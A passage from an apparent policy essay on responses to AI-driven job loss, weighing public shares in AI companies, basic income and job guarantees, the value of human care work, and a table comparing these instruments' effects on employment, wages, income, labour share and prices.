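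Shared ownership targets the owners' gains directly. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Bernie Sanders would levy a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in them through shares. Sanders's office points out in the bill's findings that OpenAI has itself proposed a public wealth fund. Anna Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* for a global dividend, which would reach people in countries with no AI companies to tax.

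A public fund that owned a tenth of the machines in the country of 100 workers would pay each worker $304 a week. Someone in the pool would then have $904 instead of $600. The labour share would still be 24 per cent, but it would matter less. Such a fund holds the public's share of ownership steady, so the payments would rise and fall with profits, and a household couldn't count on them to pay the rent. Small individual accounts would take even longer to help. One that starts with $1,000 and grows by 7 per cent a year holds about $2,000 after ten years, little more than a week of Ruth's old pay. Anthropic concedes that its accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

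### Jobs or income

Sperling thinks advocates of basic income, dividends and shared ownership undervalue work and overlook how much workers' pay and bargaining power depend on full employment. In Sperling's view, they also ignore how much useful work needs doing, and their policies use up money that could have created jobs.

Sperling supports the point about work partly with history. Roosevelt's advisers told him that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than housing, feeding and supervising them on public projects. Roosevelt refused because he thought people out of work needed to keep their self-respect as well as eat. He also believed taxpayers would support a programme for longer if the people it helped were contributing, which Sperling calls a "compact of contribution". Sperling adds that men who served in the Civilian Conservation Corps earned 4.6 per cent more over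 their lives. But that estimate comes from comparing longer with shorter service, so it can't show that a cheque would have done less for them.

The stronger argument for guaranteeing jobs rather than incomes is cost. A basic income on the scale Andrew Yang proposed would cost more than $3 trillion a year. Twenty million public jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion. Spread evenly over 275 million adults, that sum comes to about $105 a week each, too little for a displaced worker to live on. Replacing lost wages through universal payments takes far more money because most of it goes to people who haven't lost a wage.

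The case for an income guarantee starts from the opposite assumption about jobs. Governments limit support for the unemployed because they fear that people will stop looking for work. Marinescu cites research finding that this effect is generally small, and argues that it matters even less when jobs are scarce everywhere. In Minsky's example, ten people compete for eight jobs, and two will be out of work however hard they all search. Pushing people towards work then makes them miserable without raising employment, so the remaining task is to make sure they have enough money.

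Advocates of a job guarantee would accept all of this and reply, correctly, that the government can create the other two jobs. Marinescu's argument therefore works against making people search for private jobs that don't exist, but much less well against offering them public ones. The remaining dispute is whether the public jobs are better than the money.

Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, says that work doesn't give most Americans meaning, and that people find purpose in their connections to others in their community, according to the university's Ford School. She also notes that people in richer countries report less sense of purpose. That comparison can't show whether work gives people purpose, because rich countries also differ from poor ones in religion, family size and much else. The Marienthal job guarantee trial can't separate the effect of work from the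 effect of income, because participants' incomes rose along with their wellbeing.

Sperling says Americans would prefer, by two to one, that aid in a heavily automated world require some kind of effort. That is evidence of what voters might support, which affects whether a programme survives, but not of what would make recipients happier.

A government could find out who prefers a job and who prefers an income alone by offering both. If everyone without a job could have $400 a week, and a guaranteed job paid $1,000, working would bring in an extra $600, or $15 an hour for a 40-hour week. People who valued the company and routine of work would take the job, and people who were caring for relatives would keep the $400. Nobody would lose the $400 by refusing a job, which would ease the fear that a guarantee becomes compulsory. Offering both would cost more than a guarantee alone, because some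 people who would have taken a job to avoid destitution would stay at home.

Sperling would narrow the gap between a job guarantee and an income guarantee by broadening the definition of work. A parent who cares for her own disabled child isn't counted as having a job, though someone paid to care for a neighbour's child is. He would consider tax relief or even pay for the parent, if there were clear standards and checks against fraud. A programme that pays for care at home, studies and community service begins to look like an income guarantee that requires paperwork.

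### Work that a machine could also do

The economic case for guaranteed jobs depends on somebody wanting the work done by a person. James Pethokoukis quotes a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work), which argues that people used to know they would be missed if they stopped working, but that in the world it describes "we would not be missed".

The work of someone in a guaranteed job is worth what it would cost to have a machine do it, plus whatever extra people will pay to have a human do it. If the government put Ruth to work translating insurance claims, an hour of her work would be worth only the $2 it would cost to have a machine do the same work, because the insurer doesn't care who translates the claims. If a care robot could visit a frail man for $10 an hour, an hour's visit from Ruth would be worth $10, and perhaps a good deal more if he would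 rather talk to her.

If the government would support Ruth anyway, the value of her work only has to cover the cost of supervisors and materials. If those cost $5 an hour, translating claims loses $3 an hour and the visits gain at least $5. The government would do better to give Ruth the money than to pay her to translate claims.

Casar's bill deals with this by requiring that a person do the main duties of each job. That rule doesn't ensure that anyone wants a person to do them. A better test would let the people who receive a service choose. If a county offered its pensioners free visits from either a person or a machine, the share who chose the person would show how many of the jobs had a use beyond employing someone.

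Sperling thinks there is large demand for what he calls "double dignity" jobs, which pay well and help others live with dignity. Between 8 and 16 million Americans have conditions such as autism and cerebral palsy. About 1.5 million support workers look after people in this group, and some 40 per cent of those workers leave within a year because the pay is so low. Eight million pupils attend schools with no counsellor. A Brookings essay describes an imagined world with small classes, unhurried nurses and care for the old, all provided by people.

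Some of these shortages could not absorb many displaced workers. American schools have one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils. Halving the number of pupils per psychologist would take about 44,000 more psychologists, each with years of training, while the pool in the gloomiest budget scenario has 10 million people. Most of the jobs would have to be in home care, childcare and classroom help. Sperling himself says it is unrealistic to expect every laid-off programmer to become a carer.

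He also suggests that the government could guarantee home care to everyone with a proven need, then hire however many people that took. This fixes the amount of care and lets the number of jobs vary with it, whereas a job guarantee fixes the offer of work, and officials must then find useful things for people to do. The care guarantee makes useless jobs less likely, but it can leave people without work once enough carers have been hired.

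Tastes may change as well. Sperling remarks that technologists have no special competence to judge how much people need other people, but economists have none either. Children who grow up with patient AI tutors may not share their grandparents' preference for a human one. A government that hired 5 million carers because of today's preferences would be betting that those preferences will last, as the wool industry bet that mills would always pay extra for wool.

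Pethokoukis's quotation is about the economy as a whole, which might run without most workers. But a frail man would miss Ruth if she stopped coming, even if a robot replaced her the same afternoon.

The table sets each instrument against the five variables.

| Instrument | Number in work | Wage floor | Household income | Labour share | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee, frozen wage | Held | Held in dollars, eroded by inflation | A minimum for those who can work | Can fall freely | Some restraint, if the government also limits demand |
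| Job guarantee, wage tied to prices | Held | Held in purchasing power | A minimum for those who can work | Can fall freely | Price shocks grow |
| Job guarantee, wage tied to average pay | Held | Held relative to other workers | A minimum for those who can work | Falls if all pay lags | No anchor |
| Job guarantee, wage tied to real GDP per head | Held | Rises with output | A minimum that grows | Falls more slowly | Anchored only if pay and output rise together |
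| Job grants from an AI tax | Rises as far as the money goes | Only in the funded jobs | Helps those hired | Little effect | Little effect |
| Shorter working week | Rises | No effect | Falls unless hourly pay rises | Depends on hourly pay | Rises if firms pass on higher hourly pay |
| Unemployment and wage insurance | No direct effect | No effect | Held near its old level for a time | No effect | No anchor |
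| Universal cash payment | May fall slightly | None, though people can refuse bad jobs | A minimum for everyone | No effect, but matters less | No anchor |
| Public shares in AI companies | No effect | No effect | Rises and falls with profits | No effect, but matters less | No anchor |
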